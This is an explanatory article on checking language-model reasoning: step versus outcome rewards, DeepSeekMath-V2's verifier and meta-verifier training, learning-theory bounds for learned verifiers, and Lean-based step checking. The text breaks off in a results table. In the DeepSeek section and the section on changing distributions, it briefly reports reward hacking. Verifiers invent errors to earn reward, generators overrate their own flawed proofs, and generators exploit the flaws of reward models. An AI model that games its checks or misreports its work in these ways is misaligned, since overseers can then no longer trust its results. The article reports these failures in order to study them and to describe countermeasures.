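A theoretical argument also suggests that step labels matter less than people assumed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, learning from final outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step-level rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The result is encouraging for anyone who only wants a generator to produce more right answers. It is less relevant to catching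 a bad step behind a right answer, because an outcome reward treats that trace as a success.

### Verifiers that write a critique

The verifiers of Cobbe and Uesato output a number without giving a reason. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to reason about a solution in text before giving its verdict. Such a verifier can also write several assessments of the same solution and take a majority vote. Using it to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 5% to 45.3% on a set of algorithmic tasks. According to *PRO-Step*, the later system GenPRM likewise writes a rationale before it labels each step of a solution.

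When a verifier writes down the errors it reports in a proof, someone can check whether they exist. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek based their training method for DeepSeekMath-V2 on this idea. The model writes proofs in ordinary language. A verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap. The rubric also requires a proof that relies on a result from the literature to prove that result.

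The training works as follows.

1. Collect graded proofs. The team gathered 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had an earlier model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them.
2. Train the verifier. It reads a proof, lists the issues and gives a grade s′. If the mathematicians' grade is s, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. Train a checker for the verifier. A verifier can earn the full reward in step 2 by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the errors. Mathematicians therefore graded the critiques too, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict their grades. The team then continued to train the verifier with the reward from step 2 multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
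4. Train the generator. It starts from the parameters of the trained verifier and earns reward when the verifier gives its proofs high grades. It also has to grade its own proofs.
5. Label new proofs. The better generator writes proofs with subtler errors, and these become new training examples for the verifier.
6. Return to step 2 with the enlarged data set.

The self-grading in step 4 addressed a particular failure. When the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. In the new scheme, a response in the required format earns

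R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-critique).

The verifier grades the proof, the accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two grades, and the quality is a meta-verification score. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it grades the proof accurately and its critique is flawless. It receives 0 if it gives the same proof full marks. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so solving the problem remains the best strategy.

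For the labels in step 5, the verifier writes many independent critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier makes several checks of each critique that reports an issue. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no critique contains a legitimate issue, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. However, a flawed proof will enter the training data as correct if both the verifier and the meta-verifier miss its error.

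Some of the reported gains are hard to interpret because the system graded itself. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out examples, but the verifier had been trained to raise that score. The contest results are better evidence because mathematicians graded the final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, the same number as Seed-Prover. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

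These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were up. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. This is encouraging, but a few dozen contest problems cannot establish the verifier's error rate on proofs in general.

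### How many examples are enough

A good contest score is no guarantee about the next proof. Balcan and colleagues ask how many labeled traces a learner needs before it can have one. They work in the framework of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", where the learner has to find a rule that is nearly right and may fail to do so only with small probability. Their simplest version, SVPAC ("simply-verifiably-PAC"), has these ingredients:

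- D is a fixed but unknown probability distribution over problems with their traces, some correct and some faulty. No trace has more than T steps.
- H is the verifier class, the set of candidates from which the learner chooses, and |H| is their number.
- h* is a perfect verifier. The assumption that H contains it is called realizability.
- The training sample consists of m traces drawn independently from D. Each has a label, which is either "correct" or the position of the first faulty step.

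A candidate makes a mistake on a trace if its verdict differs from the correct label, and its error is the probability that this happens on a random trace from D.

The learning rule is to pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training sample. There is always at least one, because h* never makes a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier has an error of at most ε, provided that

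m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

To prove this, call a candidate bad if its error is greater than ε. The chance that a bad candidate classifies one random trace correctly is less than 1 − ε. The traces are independent, so the chance that it classifies all m correctly is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

There are at most |H| bad candidates. The probability that at least one of them survives the whole sample is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, so it is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this expression to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. If no bad candidate survives, any survivor the learner picks has an error of at most ε.

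Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and wants an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Then ln 1,000 is about 6.91, ln(1/0.01) is about 4.61, and

m ≥ (1/0.05)(6.91 + 4.61) ≈ 230.3,

so 231 labeled traces are enough. Any one bad candidate has only about a 7 in a million chance of getting all 231 right, which is why even a thousand of them are unlikely to produce a survivor.

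The number of traces needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million candidates require 369 traces, because multiplying |H| by 1,000 adds only 6.91 inside the brackets. With the original 1,000 candidates, halving ε to 2.5% doubles the requirement to 461. The bound does not depend on the length of the traces, although an expert may need much more time to label a long one.

Balcan and colleagues give the example of K language models as the candidate verifiers, which could be one model with K different sets of instructions. The bound on the number of traces then grows with log K. It is much less useful for training a neural network from scratch, where every setting of the parameters is a candidate. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, and at the same ε and δ the bound is about 1.6 trillion traces. Uesato and colleagues trained their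 step-level verifier on 1,560 traces. Neural networks often learn from far less data than this kind of counting suggests, so the theorem does not explain why verifiers like DeepSeek's work.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

When H is infinite, ln |H| is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. But many verifiers in an infinite class may give the same answers on any realistic sample. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how varied their answers can be.

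Each input is a problem together with a prefix of a trace. A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ possible patterns of YES and NO. The class H shatters the set if, for each pattern, some verifier in H produces it. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. A class of 1,000 verifiers has a VC dimension of at most 9, because shattering ten inputs would take 1,024 different verifiers.

Balcan and colleagues illustrate the infinite case with a toy class of verifiers that can be thought of as checking a travel budget. The problem is a starting sum, each step spends part of it, and a verifier returns YES if the money left lies between a lower and an upper limit. Each pair of limits gives a different verifier, so there are infinitely many. If one trace leaves $100 and another leaves $200, suitable limits can accept both, either one alone, or neither. If a third trace leaves $300, no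 pair of limits can accept the first and third traces but reject the second, because a range that includes 100 and 300 also includes 200. The same holds for any three amounts, so the VC dimension is 2.

For a class with VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues show that the required number of traces is

m = O((1/ε)(d log T + log(1/δ))),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The quantity d log T takes the place of ln |H|. (The textbook bound for picking any consistent candidate has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on this term, which the theorem leaves out.)

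The factor log T appears because checking a trace can take up to T runs of the verifier, one for each prefix, so a sample of m traces can involve up to mT answers. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (emT/d)^d of the 2^(mT) possible patterns of answers once mT is at least d, where e is about 2.718. This limit grows only polynomially with T, and the number of examples needed depends on its logarithm, which grows like log T. Going from traces of at most 10 steps to traces of at most 100 doubles log T, so it requires at most about twice as many examples.

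### When the traces change or no candidate is perfect

The guarantee holds only for new traces from the same distribution D, so a verifier trained on grade-school arithmetic may fail on olympiad proofs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that on these harder problems they did worse than ordinary language models instructed to criticize each step.

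The verifier's feedback can also change the distribution. If the verifier rejects a step and the generator rewrites it, the new trace no longer comes from D. Training a generator directly on a process reward model's scores is even riskier, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, because the generator can learn to exploit the model's flaws. DeepSeek's repeated relabeling is a practical response to this problem, but the SVPAC theorem would apply at best to one round at a time.

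Even for traces from D, the bound doesn't distinguish between soundness and completeness mistakes. If only 4% of the traces in D are faulty, a verifier that always returns YES meets the 5% error target. The learning rule would very probably eliminate this verifier, since about nine of the 231 traces would be faulty. But the surviving candidate could still make all its mistakes by accepting bad reasoning. Balcan and colleagues also study verifiers that never accept a faulty trace, which requires stronger assumptions.

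Realizability is a strong assumption too. It fails if every candidate verifier makes some mistakes or if the labels are inconsistent. The annotators in the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues often disagreed about the first faulty step, and no verifier can match two conflicting labels for the same solution. With enough data, there may then be no candidate that fits the whole sample, so the learner cannot follow the rule of picking one that does.

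For this situation, which learning theorists call the agnostic setting, Balcan and colleagues have the learner choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the sample. The goal is also more modest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier's error should exceed that of the best candidate in H by no more than ε. They show that

m = O((1/ε²)(log |H| + log(1/δ)))

traces are enough. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. For one candidate, the chance that its error rate on the sample differs from its true error by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Summing over all candidates gives 2|H|e^(−mε²/2), and setting this to be at most δ gives m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)). If every sample error is within ε/2 of the true one, the candidate that looks best can be worse than the one that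 is best by at most ε.

With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 9,765 labeled traces, about 42 times as many as before. A single mistake no longer disqualifies a candidate, so the learner has to estimate and compare error rates, and telling a rate of 20% from one of 25% takes far more data than detecting that a rate is not zero. The result may also be less useful, because if the best of the 1,000 candidates misjudges 20% of traces, the guarantee allows the chosen one to misjudge 25%.

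## Learning which reasoning steps count as axioms

A proof checker never accepts a faulty proof, whoever wrote it and however many attempts came before. The SVPAC guarantee is much weaker because it covers only traces from the same distribution as the training data. A learned verifier can match the proof checker's guarantee, but only under strong assumptions, and it can need anywhere from a few hundred to many millions of examples.

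In *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025, the preprint of their NeurIPS paper), Balcan, Blum and colleagues call the stronger goal trustable verification, or TVPAC ("trustably-verifiably-PAC"). Problems still come at random from an unknown distribution D, but the traces can be anything. For most problems, the verifier has to give the right verdict on every possible trace, including one a generator wrote after a hundred rejections. With 1,000 possible steps and six steps per trace, each problem has 10¹⁸ possible traces.

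### The gold-standard reasoner

Nobody can label that many traces, so the learner gets its examples from a gold-standard reasoner, a source of guaranteed correct traces. For a problem x, the set g(x) contains the traces that this reasoner accepts as correct. One such reasoner is a program that solves logic puzzles with a fixed search rule, which gives one trace per puzzle.

The definition assumes that the set Σ of possible steps is finite. It also makes g the only standard of correctness, so a valid argument that the gold-standard reasoner would never produce counts as faulty. With that understood, a verifier can have three properties on a problem x:

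- It is complete if it accepts every trace in g(x).
- It is overall sound if it accepts no full-length trace outside g(x).
- It is stepwise sound if it also returns NO at the first step where a trace departs from g(x).

A learner achieves TVPAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a verifier that is complete and sound on all but a fraction ε of problems. Outside that fraction, the verifier makes no mistakes on any trace. In SVPAC, ε was a fraction of traces rather than problems.

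### When each problem has few correct traces

Suppose first that each problem has at most k correct traces, where k is small, and that the learner sees all of them for each training problem. The learner can then make its own negative examples without human labeling. It takes the opening steps of a correct trace, replaces the last of them with any step that no correct trace has at that point, and labels the result NO. If a problem has only one correct trace, with six steps each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, this yields 6 × 999 = 5,994 negative examples.

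These one-step deviations are enough to cover all 10¹⁸ traces. Every faulty trace matches some correct trace until its first deviation, and the prefix ending there is one of the negative examples. A verifier that returns NO on all the negative examples therefore rejects every faulty trace, whatever steps come after the deviation.

The rest of the proof and the bound are the same as for SVPAC, with problems in place of traces. With 1,000 candidates, 231 training problems are again enough for an error of 5% with 99% confidence. For an infinite class with VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues give the bound O((1/ε)(d log(kT|Σ|) + log(1/δ))), where T is the number of steps in a trace.

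The examples are harder to collect than in SVPAC because the learner needs every correct trace for each training problem, but having these traces can reduce an expert's work. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues note that if a problem has only a few correct traces, a list of them is enough to check whether any prefix is right, even when the prefix comes from a generator that is adapting to the verifier.

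### Checking that amounts to solving

A stepwise sound verifier checks more than validity. It would reject the trace from the first section that multiplies n² = 2m² by one number after another, because the gold-standard reasoner never takes such aimless steps. A generator can therefore use the verifier to identify which steps lead to a solution.

If each problem has exactly one correct trace, verifying is as hard as solving. A solver can try each possible first step until the verifier returns YES, keep that step, and do the same for each later step. With six steps and 1,000 possibilities for each, this takes at most 6,000 calls to the verifier. Conversely, anyone with a generator that produces the correct trace can check a trace by comparing the two.

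The equivalence links verifiers to the theory of learning generators. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a generator that produces each token by applying the same function to everything written so far. The first bounds on the number of example traces needed to learn such a generator grew with the logarithm of the trace length. Later work has removed this dependence on length. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, do so by training several generators on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by majority vote. For 50-token traces and 99% confidence, 14 generators are enough. At every point in a typical trace, most of the generators are right, though different ones may err at different points. A verifier that compares traces with the output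 of this vote has the same guarantee.

The equivalence holds only if the set of steps is small. If a step is any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps, which is too many to try.

It also fails for a verifier that is only overall sound. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with logical formulas that are true under exactly one assignment of values to their variables. If each step sets one variable, a verifier can easily check the formula once every variable has a value. But no efficient randomized method can find the assignment if RP ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A stepwise sound verifier would have to reject the first wrong value, so one could find the whole assignment by using it to test each variable in turn. Like the overall sound verifier, a proof assistant can check a finished proof, but it does not show the user when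 a valid step leads nowhere.

### When there are many correct traces

Most problems of interest have far more correct solutions than anyone can list. Even the six-step proof about √2 can be written with its steps in a different order, with extra algebra, or with a different way of reaching the contradiction. In this setting, the gold-standard reasoner supplies one random correct trace for each training problem, as a randomized puzzle solver would.

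The learner can no longer make negative examples, because a step that departs from the one trace it has seen may belong to another correct trace, so it has to learn from positive examples alone. The goal is also slightly weaker. On each problem, the verifier must accept at least a fraction γ of the correct traces, weighted by how often the gold-standard reasoner produces them, and it still may not accept any faulty full-length trace. Balcan and colleagues call this goal γ-TVPAC and write γ = 1 − η for a small η.

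Their algorithm has two steps.

1. Keep every candidate in H that accepts all the training traces, and discard the rest.
2. Accept a new trace only if every remaining candidate accepts it.

The resulting verifier never accepts a faulty trace. By realizability, H contains a perfect verifier h*. All the training traces are correct, so h* accepts them and is never discarded. If the resulting verifier accepts a new trace, then every remaining candidate accepts it, including h*. Since h* accepts only correct traces, the new trace is correct.

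This proof holds for any number of examples, so the algorithm is sound on every problem even before the first training trace, when it accepts only what all the candidates accept. More examples make it less strict but do not affect its soundness.

The number of examples matters for how many correct traces it accepts. Feras Saad pointed out a problem in the original proof of the bound, and the corrected version works with sets of candidates. A single candidate may wrongly reject very few traces, but the algorithm rejects a trace if any remaining candidate does, so many small errors can add up. Call a set of candidates harmful if the chance that at least one of its members rejects a random correct trace is ηε or more. All members of a given harmful set survive m training traces with probability at most (1 − ηε)^m, which is at most e^(−mηε). There are at most 2^|H| sets of candidates, so the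 chance that the survivors form a harmful set is at most 2^|H| × e^(−mηε). This is at most δ if

m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε).

If the survivors do not form a harmful set, the algorithm wrongly rejects a random correct trace with probability below ηε. It therefore rejects more than a fraction η of the correct traces on at most a fraction ε of problems, because otherwise that probability would exceed ηε.

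The bound now grows with |H| rather than its logarithm. For 1,000 candidates, with ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 139,551 traces, compared with 231 problems in the few-trace setting.

### One hidden forbidden set

A simple construction shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose the possible traces for a single problem are divided into 1,000 groups, and candidate i accepts every trace except those in group i. The traces in one randomly chosen group are incorrect, and all others are correct.

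Every training trace is correct, so a learner can infer from it only that its group is allowed. After 250 training traces, at least 750 of the 1,000 groups have not appeared, and the forbidden group is equally likely to be any of them. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces must accept traces from about 250 of these unseen groups, or a third of them. It therefore has about a one-third probability of accepting a faulty trace, however it was trained. For a class of |H| such candidates, any learner needs a number of traces proportional to |H|.

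A learner that must output one of the original candidates needs that many traces even if it doesn't have to accept anything, because only one candidate is sound. Without that restriction, it could be sound by always returning NO.

This class is hard to learn because the learner sees only correct traces. One labeled faulty trace would identify the forbidden group. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues find the same effect when a verifier learns from its mistakes on a stream of traces, where allowing one soundness mistake can reduce its total mistakes by |H| − 2.

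### A list of permitted steps

The lower bound describes the worst possible class, and some very large classes are much easier to learn. In the simplest example that Balcan and colleagues give, Σ consists of n candidate axioms, which are statements that a trace might assert without justification. An unknown subset of them is legitimate. Each possible subset has one verifier, which accepts a trace if every step belongs to that subset, so there are 2ⁿ verifiers.

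Here is a version with five statements that a student might cite in a number theory exam:

- A: A whole number whose square is even is itself even.
- B: A product of two odd numbers is odd.
- C: Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.
- D: For every whole number n above 1, there is a prime between n and 2n.
- E: Every odd number above 1 is prime.

The examiner lets students cite A, B, C and D without proof. E is false (9 is odd), so no correct trace contains it. The learner starts with 2⁵ = 32 candidate verifiers and does not know the examiner's list. Its training data are two correct traces, written here as the statements they cite:

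| Training trace | Statements seen so far | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | none | 32 |
| A, C, A | A, C | 8 |
| C, B | A, B, C | 4 |

The four remaining candidates permit {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and all five statements. A trace passes all four only if every step is A, B or C. So the algorithm can collect the steps that occur in correct traces and accept a new trace only if all its steps are in that collection, without keeping a list of candidates.

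It will now accept the trace "B, A", although it has never seen those two statements together. It will correctly reject "A, E", but it will also reject "A, D", which is a completeness mistake. It cannot tell D from E because neither has appeared in a correct trace.

The general bound is too large to be useful for this class. With n = 20 statements, the class contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 verifiers, and for ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the formula requires about 145 million traces.

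A direct argument gives a far smaller number. The algorithm wrongly rejects a correct trace only if the trace contains a permitted statement that it has not yet seen. Call a statement common if a random correct trace contains it with probability at least ηε/n, and rare otherwise. A given common statement is missing from all m training traces with probability at most (1 − ηε/n)^m, which is at most e^(−mηε/n). There are at most n common statements, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most n × e^(−mηε/n). Setting this to be at most δ gives

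m ≥ (n/(ηε)) ln(n/δ).

If the algorithm has seen every common statement, only rare ones can cause a wrong rejection. At most n statements are rare, and each occurs in a correct trace with probability below ηε/n, so the probability of a wrong rejection is below ηε. For n = 20, the formula gives 4,000 × ln 2,000, or about 30,400 traces.

Even that is more than necessary. The verifier that permits exactly the statements seen so far is itself one of the 2ⁿ candidates. The proof therefore doesn't have to consider all sets of candidates. It is enough that no single candidate with an error of ηε or more survives the training traces, which is the SVPAC argument again, and it gives

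m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε).

Since ln(2²⁰) is about 13.9, the bound for 20 statements is 3,694 traces. It grows linearly with the number of statements n, because ln(2ⁿ) = n ln 2. For 40 statements it is 6,467 traces, while the general bound rises to about 150 trillion.

### Intersection-closed classes

The easy classes are all intersection-closed. A finite class of verifiers is intersection-closed if, for any two verifiers in it, the class also contains the one that accepts exactly the traces they both accept. Axiom lists have this property. For example, a trace accepted by both the verifier for {A, B, C} and the verifier for {B, C, D} uses only B and C, and the class contains a verifier for {B, C}. The class with one hidden forbidden group lacks the property, because the traces that candidates 1 and 2 both accept must avoid two groups, while every candidate in the class forbids exactly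 one.

In an intersection-closed class, the algorithm always outputs the smallest verifier in the class that accepts all the training traces. Learning theorists call this the closure algorithm and have studied it since the late 1980s. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that it needs the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists other classes to which it applies, including boxes with sides parallel to the axes and subspaces of a linear space. Negative examples never affect its output, so it works just as well without them.

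The travel-budget verifiers from the previous section form another such class. The closure algorithm takes the smallest and largest amounts left over in any correct trace as its limits. Balcan and colleagues show that O((d + log(1/δ))/(ηε)) traces are enough for an intersection-closed class with VC dimension d, even an infinite one like this. The bound does not depend on the length of the traces.

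*Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, also covers verifiers that learn from a stream of traces. It shows that for a finite class like the axiom lists, a verifier that makes no soundness mistakes need not make more mistakes in total than one allowed to make both soundness and completeness mistakes.

### Learning the legal moves of a puzzle

In the axiom example, a step is either always allowed or never allowed, but Balcan and colleagues also give an example where whether a step is allowed depends on the situation. The points of a graph are the states of a puzzle, and the edges are moves between them. A trace is a path through the graph. The problem statement may reveal some of the legal edges, and the others are hidden. There is one verifier for each possible set of hidden edges.

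The closure algorithm starts with an empty list of hidden edges. Whenever a correct trace uses an edge that is not in the problem statement, the algorithm adds that edge to the list. It accepts a new trace if every edge in the trace is either on the list or in the problem statement.

The puzzle of the farmer, the fox, the chicken and the corn fits this description. The farmer has to ferry all three across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. If he is not there, the fox eats the chicken and the chicken eats the corn. Each of the four can be on either bank, which gives 16 states and 120 possible edges between them. With none of the edges revealed, there are 2¹²⁰ verifiers, or about 10³⁶. At the same error and confidence levels as before, the bound for intersection-closed classes is 17,557 traces.

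In practice, two example solutions may be enough. Only 10 of the 120 edges are legal moves. The puzzle has two shortest solutions, each with seven crossings, and together they use all 10. A verifier trained on one of them accepts only its seven moves, so it wrongly rejects the other solution. Trained on both, it judges every possible sequence of moves correctly, without being given the rule about what can't be left together. The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for any set of legal moves and any distribution of problems.

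This verifier would still accept a trace in which the farmer rows the chicken back and forth forever. The version of the puzzle in *Verify to Amplify* prevents this by requiring a trace to start with everyone on the left bank and end with everyone on the right.

### A proof checker with a learned rule list

Like Lean, a verifier of this kind has an explicit list of what it permits, which anyone can read, and it rejects everything else. The closure algorithm infers this list from accepted work, whereas Lean's developers wrote its rules and its users agreed on three axioms.

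Inferring the allowed axioms from finished proofs would probably work well for Lean, because its axioms are fixed statements that a proof may use at any point. Someone could run `#print axioms` on a large sample of finished Mathlib theorems and collect the axioms it lists. These should be only the three standard ones. A verifier with that list would reject proofs that use `sorryAx` or any newly invented axiom.

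Rules of inference, by contrast, are schemas, or patterns with gaps in them. One of the most basic allows one to conclude Q from P and "P implies Q", for any statements P and Q. It has infinitely many instances, and whether a given instance is legitimate depends on the earlier lines of the proof. In the proof about √2, "m² is even" is a valid step only after a line such as m² = 2k².

A learner that treats such steps as axioms will make mistakes. The faulty proof about √2 contained the step "k = m". The same step appears in many correct proofs, where earlier lines justify it. If the learner adds "k = m" to its list, it will accept the step anywhere, including in a proof where k and m are different numbers. The theorem that the algorithm never accepts a faulty trace doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some verifier in the class is perfect, and no list of context-free steps classifies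 "k = m" correctly in every proof.

One fix is to include the context in each step, as in the puzzle, where each step records the state before and after a move. This makes the list of possible steps much longer. With 1,000 statements and steps that lead from one earlier statement to one new one, there are about a million possible steps, and the bound rises to roughly 139 million traces. Allowing two premises per step multiplies that by about another thousand.

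The more practical fix is to write the rule-matching code by hand. Each step names a rule and the earlier lines it uses. An ordinary program checks that those lines and the conclusion fit the rule's pattern, so the learner only has to learn which rules in a catalog are permitted. A catalog of 20 rules then requires the same 3,694 traces as 20 axioms, however many instances each rule has.

Each step must be labeled with the rule it uses. If an unlabeled step fits two patterns in the catalog, a correct trace containing it shows that at least one of the two rules is permitted, but not which. One remaining candidate may permit only the first rule and another only the second, and the set of traces that both accept need not be the set accepted by any single list in the class. The class is therefore no longer intersection-closed. The algorithm remains sound, but the small bound no longer applies.

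The catalog also has to contain the right rules. Suppose it includes "divide both sides by the same expression" but no version that requires the expression to be nonzero. Correct proofs often divide by nonzero expressions, so the learner will put the rule on its list, and the verifier will then accept a division by zero. Leaving the rule out would make the verifier reject many correct proofs. No list drawn from this catalog is perfect, so the guarantee fails, and the failure can't be detected from the training data.

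The result is a proof checker with a learned rule list. People have to write the patterns and the matching program, and translate prose into steps that name their rules. That translation is most of the work of formalization, which learned verifiers were supposed to avoid. Learning the list is useful where experts share a set of patterns but have never agreed on which ones are acceptable, for example when each hospital or examiner has its own list.

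### Unseen steps and wrong examples

The verifier rejects any step that was absent from its training traces, even if the step is sound. If a valid rule occurs in one in 10,000 correct traces, there is about a 69% chance that none of 3,694 training traces contains it. The bound allows for these rejections because traces that resemble the training data seldom use such rules.

Soundness holds for any generator, but the completeness guarantee, that the verifier accepts a fraction 1 − η of correct traces, covers only traces from the gold-standard reasoner. The generator under test may often use a valid step that the gold-standard reasoner never uses. The verifier will then reject every trace containing that step, and the theorem will still hold. This is a serious drawback for original mathematics, because the verifier is most likely to reject new kinds of argument.

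Wrong training examples do more damage because they make the verifier unsound. If even one trace labeled correct in the number theory exam cites statement E, the learner adds E to its list, and the verifier will accept the claim that 9 is prime from then on. Later examples can't correct this because the list only grows.

More data makes the problem worse. If one in 1,000 training traces contains a forbidden step, a sample of 3,694 traces has about a 2.5% chance of containing none, and doubling the sample reduces this to 0.06%. Requiring a step to appear in several traces before it joins the list would help against isolated errors. But the learner would then have only a statistical guarantee of soundness, and it would need more examples to learn the rarer rules.

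Balcan and colleagues prove an agnostic bound, which applies when a class contains no perfect verifier. They extend it to the setting with few correct traces per problem, but not to the setting discussed here. Even where the bound holds, the best verifier in the class may accept faulty traces.

This approach therefore depends on how accurate the gold-standard traces are, and selecting them by correct final answer leaves in too many errors. At the error rate that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions with correct answers, a training set of 3,694 such solutions would include more than 500 faulty ones.

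## The view that formal and learned checks should be combined

In the combined approach, a formal tool checks as much as it can and a language model checks the rest. Some researchers translate each step of a written solution into Lean and try to prove it. Others use Lean only to build training data for a verifier that reads English. For law, medicine and planning, researchers write the steps in a simpler logic and check them against stated premises.

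In all of these systems, a language model still makes some judgment that no kernel can check, and a mistake there can make the verdict wrong.

### From written steps to Lean theorems

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first system to check a language model's written mathematics with Lean 4. In one of their examples, a model has to find the original price of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The system checks the step in the model's solution that gives the price as $36.

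1. A language model splits the solution into single steps.
2. GPT-4o decides whether the step needs checking. If it does, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would support the step, taking the hypotheses from the question and the earlier steps. Here the hypotheses are that the sale price is 14.40 and that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price. The goal is that the original price is 36.
3. Lean checks that the theorem is well formed. GPT-4o gets up to three attempts.
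4. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one.

Lean accepts a proof of the shirt theorem, which confirms the division. But the factor 0.4 came from GPT-4o's reading of "60% off". A translator that misread "60% off" as "60% of" would write 0.6, and Lean would then accept a proof that the original price was $24.

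Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, no valid translation, proved, or translated but not proved. A step in the last state may still be correct, because the translator may have turned it into a false theorem or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. In a sample of 43,652 steps, GPT-4o produced valid Lean theorems for 30,809 (about 71%), and the prover proved 25,017 of these. Solutions containing a proved step reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for those containing an unproved step. A failed proof therefore roughly halves the odds of a right answer, which is too weak a signal for rejecting a solution.

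Liu and colleagues therefore feed the whole sequence of states to a tiny neural network trained on solutions with known answers. The network receives only which of the four states each step ended in, not the text of the solution, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The system combines this score with that of a process reward model by weighted multiplication, so a score near zero from either one makes the combined score low. It then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions.

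The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, show how much Lean contributes:

| Way of choosing the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote among five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Lean states alone | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| Best process reward model alone | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Best pair of learned scorers, without Lean | 59.6% | 79.8% |
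| Lean states with a process reward model (Safe) | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 87.8% |

The Lean states carry information, since for Llama they beat a majority vote without any access to the text. But a second learned scorer helps almost as much as Lean does, at 59.6% against 60.0%, a difference of about two problems. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-Math, at 50.1% against 52.4%. Checking a step with Lean also takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

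In this design, a learned model gives the final score, using Lean's results as one input. A solution with several unproved steps can therefore score higher than one in which Lean verified every step.

### Trying to disprove a step

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tests the translation and tries to refute the step. It runs while the model is still solving the problem, so the model can act on the result.

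Suppose a model working on the shirt problem writes that the original price was $24. It pauses and sends the claim, along with the facts the claim relies on, to a checking tool. A translation model turns these into a Lean theorem, and Lean checks that the theorem compiles. A language model then translates the theorem back into English and judges whether it still means the same as the original claim. If the translation model had written 0.6 instead of 0.4, the English version would read "60% of the original price", and the language model might notice the difference.

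Next, a prover tries to prove both the claim and its negation. The negation is easy to prove here, because 40% of $24 is $9.60, not $14.40. The tool reports that the step is incorrect, and the model revises it. Liu and colleagues' design would have left this false step in the same state as a true step that was too hard for the prover.

If the tool finds no acceptable translation, or proves neither the claim nor its negation, it reports a verification failure. The model may then try another approach, or it may continue cautiously and check the step itself. The argument can therefore continue past a step that Lean cannot settle, relying on the model's own judgment that the step is correct.

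The tool also stores every step it has proved. When it translates a new step, it retrieves the three most relevant stored steps and can include them as hypotheses. This lets a later theorem build on earlier results, much as a line of a Lean proof does.

Ospanov and colleagues tested the system on four sets of problems. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
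|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 95.8% | 50.0% | 79.8% | 25.6% |
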